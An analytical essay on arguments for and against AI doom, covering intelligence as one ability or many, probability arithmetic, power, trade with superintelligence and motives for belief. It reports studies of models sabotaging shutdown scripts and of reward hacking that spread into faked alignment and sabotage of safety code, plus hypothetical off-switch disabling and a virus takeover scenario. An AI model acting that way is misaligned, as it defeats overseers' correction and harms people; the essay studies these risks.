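Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which it calls a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the contingent world, there are many separate abilities, but companies improve all of them because customers want them, so benchmark scores look much the same as in the deep world.

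AI's history has examples of both the deep world and the contingent one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. But language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks. The deep world is closer to Shapira's picture of a general goal-achieving system, and the contingent world is closer to Pinsof's bundle of abilities.

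Epoch AI sees Claude's profile as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding hadn't also made its models exceptional at maths. It sees stronger evidence in the money companies spend on practice material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills spread easily. But this material may also improve the models broadly. A better test would check whether models with high general scores also do well on a benchmark unlike anything in their training data. That is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what the models trained on.

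In the contingent world, companies would have to pay for each improvement separately, so progress would depend heavily on continued investment. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to what companies can add this way.

### Broad abilities with strange gaps

The best general-purpose models of late 2026 prove open conjectures in mathematics, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and forecast world events about as well as professional forecasters. Whatever is inside these models, a single one can now work in all these fields, so Pinsof can't treat AI as a collection of narrow programs like chess engines.

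AI models' failures are less familiar. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and weaknesses in ways that people don't. One of their examples is a system that labels photographs correctly but gives an absurd answer when someone changes an image too slightly for people to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these systems were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. This counts against the view, common among critics, that such errors prove the system understands nothing. Optical illusions fool people in a similar way without showing that people are stupid.

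Strange intelligence supports Pinsof's claims about scales and context, but it doesn't make AI's mistakes reassuring. Human abilities tend to go together, so a person who confused a strawberry with a poodle would probably be bad at much else, but an AI that makes the same mistake could still be superb at chemistry. High scores can mislead too. An IQ test works for people because skill at its puzzles goes along with other abilities, which a model that is good at the puzzles may lack. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* therefore warns both sceptics and enthusiasts against judging a model by a handful of tasks.

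The gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks may be more important than its occasional silly errors. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call this gap a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. A program can check a mathematical proof or run tests on code, so a company can train a model on huge numbers of such problems and mark its answers automatically. An expert needs much longer to judge whether a research question was worth asking, and experts may disagree.

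Kapoor and colleagues are measuring the gap by testing AI agents on long, messy projects, including AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. This suggests that the agents couldn't yet do the whole job well, from choosing a question to writing up a convincing answer. It doesn't show that they were worse than a typical researcher, because good conferences reject most papers by people too. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

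This is some of the best AI evidence for Pinsof's claim that an ability works only in its context, because the models are strongest at the kind of work that is easiest to practise and mark. It also limits what the benchmark studies can show. Researchers need a score for every model, so most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to mark. A general factor across dozens of them may have little to do with tasks that nobody can mark quickly.

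The boundary can move, though. Companies can pay experts to grade open-ended work or train other models to grade it, and skills learned on easily marked problems may carry over to other problems. How much they carry over again depends on whether the real world is closer to the deep world or the contingent one.

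## From many abilities to a low risk of extinction

An AI with very broad abilities might still leave people alone, or try to overpower them and fail. So even someone who rejects Pinsof's view of intelligence can doubt that doom is likely.

### Multiplying the doubts

Pinsof thinks doomers make many questionable assumptions, and every extra assumption makes a conclusion less likely. The four steps of the standard argument easily expand into ten assumptions. Step 1 alone assumes that progress continues, that governments don't stop it, and that skills learned on computers carry over to laboratories and factories. Someone could find every assumption likely and still think doom unlikely. If ten independent assumptions each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

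But the assumptions may not be independent. Suppose they all depend on one underlying claim, such as that intelligence is a general power to achieve goals, and that this claim has a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also that each assumption has a 97% chance of being true if the claim is true and a 63% chance if it's false. Each assumption still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are true is now (0.97¹⁰ + 0.63¹⁰) / 2, or about 37%.

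In this example, someone sure that the fact holds gets a P(doom) of 74%, and someone sure that it doesn't gets 1%. A single disagreement about intelligence could therefore put two people at opposite ends of the debate, even if they reason the same way about everything else.

Shapira had addressed the many-assumptions argument a month before he met Pinsof. His debate with Robin Hanson, whose P(doom) was below 1%, led him to record a follow-up. MyPodcastData lists one of its chapters as "Conjunction Argument for Low P(Doom)". Shapira thinks doom is the default expectation, so the burden of proof falls on people who expect to survive.

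Nate Soares made a similar case in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022), arguing that a good outcome requires many things to go right. If survival needed ten independent things, each with an 80% chance, P(doom) would be 89%. This is the same multiplication as before, so it can't show whether doom or survival needs the long list of assumptions.

There may also be several routes to doom. If two independent routes each had an 11% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 20%, and with five such routes it would be 43%. In practice the routes are not independent, because nearly all of them require an AI much more capable than people, so anything that rules out such an AI rules out nearly all of them.

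Critics also have trouble deciding which assumptions to count. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that they can find no standard argument to answer and no text that unites the AI safety community. A critic may refute an assumption that other doomers never made. Doomers can reasonably reply that a danger with several causes will have several arguments for it, but their case becomes hard to test if they add a new argument whenever a critic refutes an old one.

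### Would AI want power?

People want power and fear death because ancestors with those drives left more descendants, and AI has no such ancestors. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate, and that people confuse the two because evolution gave us both. Their argument fits well with Pinsof's account of human motives, in which people chase status and safety because of natural selection.

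Deep Dish, the blog of a former doomer, draws a related distinction between intelligence and agency. An amoeba acts in the world but has almost no intelligence. So an AI could, in principle, be brilliant and have very little agency. But companies now sell AI agents, and they deliberately give them agency by training them to pursue goals through long series of actions.

Instrumental convergence doesn't require evolved drives either. Suppose an AI cares only about finishing a long calculation, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it finishes 95% of the time. If it tries to disable the switch, it finishes unless people catch it and shut it down. A weaker AI that people would catch 20% of the time does better by leaving the switch alone, but a stronger one that they would catch only 1% of the time does better by disabling it, because its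 chance of finishing rises to 99%. Neither AI fears death, and the weaker one's good behaviour is little evidence of what the stronger one would do.

The example depends on the AI caring about nothing except finishing the calculation. Disabling the switch raises the stronger AI's chance of finishing by only four percentage points. If it valued obeying people even a twentieth as much as finishing, it would leave the switch alone.

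AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examines what kind of agent the doom argument depends on. One person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes could both be happy with red cubes. But if both need energy and there isn't enough, they become rivals. This happens to agents that want as much as possible of something, because more resources always help them. But a system can tend to produce a result without wanting everything that would help produce it. For example, a man who tidies every messy room he walks into may not want to earn money to get more rooms to tidy.

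Today's models seem to fall between the tidy man and the single-minded calculator. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. Several leading models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script to keep going. In some versions of the test, a model did so up to 97% of the time.

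Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, then looked into the cause in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was trying to finish the maths problems, which it took to be its main job. When they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped.

The models showed no sign of a survival instinct, which is reassuring. The result is less reassuring about instrumental convergence, because a model that removes an off switch to finish a task is doing what doomers predict, on a tiny scale. The clear instruction worked because training had led the models to give obedience enough weight.

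### Goals that come from training

Training also selects for certain behavior, even though AI did not evolve. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, rigging the tests earns as high a score as writing a good program, so training strengthens the cheating too.

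In his essay on happiness, Pinsof asks what natural selection could plausibly have built. Asking the same question about training suggests that AI could come to pursue high scores, or something correlated with them, instead of what its makers intended. Doomers often cite humans as a precedent, since natural selection favoured leaving descendants but produced creatures that enjoy sex and use contraception.

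In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research, though nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

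Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable was simpler and worked better. It still cheated, but mostly didn't go on to the worse behaviour. So bad goals can spread from a narrow habit, which counts against the idea that AI will have only the goals its makers gave it. But the model had help discovering the cheats, and the researchers also found ways to prevent the damage.

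Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Such a forecast also assumes that an AI with bad goals could take over, which experiments on training can't settle.

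### Would intelligence bring power?

Doomers usually assume that AI will have more power and resources than people because it will be far more intelligent, as AI Impacts says in its outline of their case. Among people, the link between intelligence and resources is weak, and the most intelligent person in a country seldom runs it. Tarmo Strenze's *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007), which pooled results from long-running studies, found a correlation of about 0.2 between people's test scores and their later income, so differences in scores account for only about 4% of the variation in income. Wealth, luck, health and connections also matter.

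However, these studies compare people with other people, who all have one body and 24 hours in a day. Chimpanzees have almost no control over whether their forests survive, and a slightly cleverer chimpanzee would have no more. Humans gained their power over other species through shared knowledge and cooperation in large groups, as in the Apollo programme. A future AI could have read most of what people have written and could run as millions of copies. It might therefore have the sources of human power that IQ scores don't measure.

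The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AI's advantage to that of parents, who have far more experience than their children and plan much better. The book imagines an AI using such an advantage to release a virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The comparison is only partly convincing, because parents are also bigger and stronger, own the house and have the law on their side. Planning would help a parent less if they had to control the child by email, from a computer the child could unplug.

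Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes the broader objection that many people in AI safety wrongly assume superintelligence will be able to "do anything". Some problems are indeed hard to solve even with great intelligence. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days. A new drug takes time to show its effects in patients, no matter how intelligent its inventor is.

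*What if superintelligence is just weak* replies to Ball that an AI doesn't need to be omnipotent to wipe people out, only better than they are. Limits such as being unable to predict the weather months ahead apply to people too. The reply is right about what winning requires, but it doesn't show that an AI would win. People start with control of the armies, power stations and chip factories, and an AI would have to overcome that lead before anyone stopped it. Companies and governments may shrink the lead by giving AI more and more of the work.

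### Trade with a superintelligence

A powerful AI might find people more useful alive, as workers and trading partners. This could be true even if AI were better than people at every job, because of comparative advantage.

Suppose that in a day an AI can write 100 programs or do 100 repairs, while a worker can write one program or do ten repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole program for each repair it does, while the worker gives up only a tenth of one. So they can both gain if the worker does repairs and trades some of them to the AI for half a program each.

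| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, after keeping 6 repairs for herself | 0.4 programs | 2 programs |
| AI's cost of getting 4 repairs | 4 programs | 2 programs |

The worker does ten repairs and trades four of them to the AI for two programs. Without trade, she would have had time to write only 0.4 of a program after doing six repairs. The AI gives up two programs for the four repairs, half as many as it would have given up to do them itself. Both would gain even if the AI were a million times faster at everything, as long as the worker still gave up less for each repair than the AI did.

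But the worker also needs land to grow her food. Suppose that land could instead hold solar panels, powering machines that write 20 extra programs a day. If she sold all ten of her repairs at the same price, she would earn five programs a day and save the AI another five, so an AI that cared only about output would gain more from her land than from her work. The AI can legally outbid her if she rents the land, and if she owns it, she is safe only while someone enforces her rights.

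Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that trade is better than theft or that wages will cover the cost of staying alive. American farms had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about three million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, so their fate would depend largely on whether they kept those rights.

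Some critics of doom expect AIs to protect those rights out of self-interest. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* describes a future in which various AIs obey existing laws and respect property because they want the precedent to protect them too. An AI that helped rob people might have to worry that a stronger AI would later rob it. This is a decent argument if the AIs are unsure which of them will be strongest. But a group can apply rules that protect its members and no one else. European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there.

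If Pinsof is right that abilities are specialised, AIs might also need one another, which would make it harder for any one of them to take over. They would need people only as long as people could do something useful that machines couldn't do more cheaply.

Shapira has argued that even aligned superintelligence would lead to a lethal equilibrium. His links for that debate include an essay by Robin Hanson on the "dream time", the present era of slack before resources tighten. The rented land example shows one way this equilibrium could arise. Each AI obeys its owner and the law, but people who own nothing can no longer afford food.

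### Motives for believing in doom

Pinsof's writing about belief focuses on what people gain from it. On OSV's podcast Infinite Loops (2023), he discussed the difference between bullshit and lying. That difference matters here because a doomer could be entirely sincere and still believe in AI doom because of the social rewards. If his general theory applies to AI doom, those rewards might include admiration for seeing a danger that others miss and loyalty from people who see it too.

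*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) connects AI doom with much older anxieties and describes the techno-utopian dream of freeing the mind from the mortal body. Such stories could help explain why predictions of doom attract an audience, but they don't show that the predictions are wrong. People told stories about plagues, which were real, long before anyone discovered bacteria.

A motive does affect how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose someone starts with a P(doom) of 20% and then hears that a group of experts has issued a warning. If the experts would warn 90% of the time when doom is coming and 30% of the time when it isn't, the warning raises the estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. Suppose a critic then shows that the experts want attention so badly that they would warn 90% of the time either way. The warning then carries no information, and the estimate goes back to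 20%. The critic would need evidence about AI to lower it below 20%.
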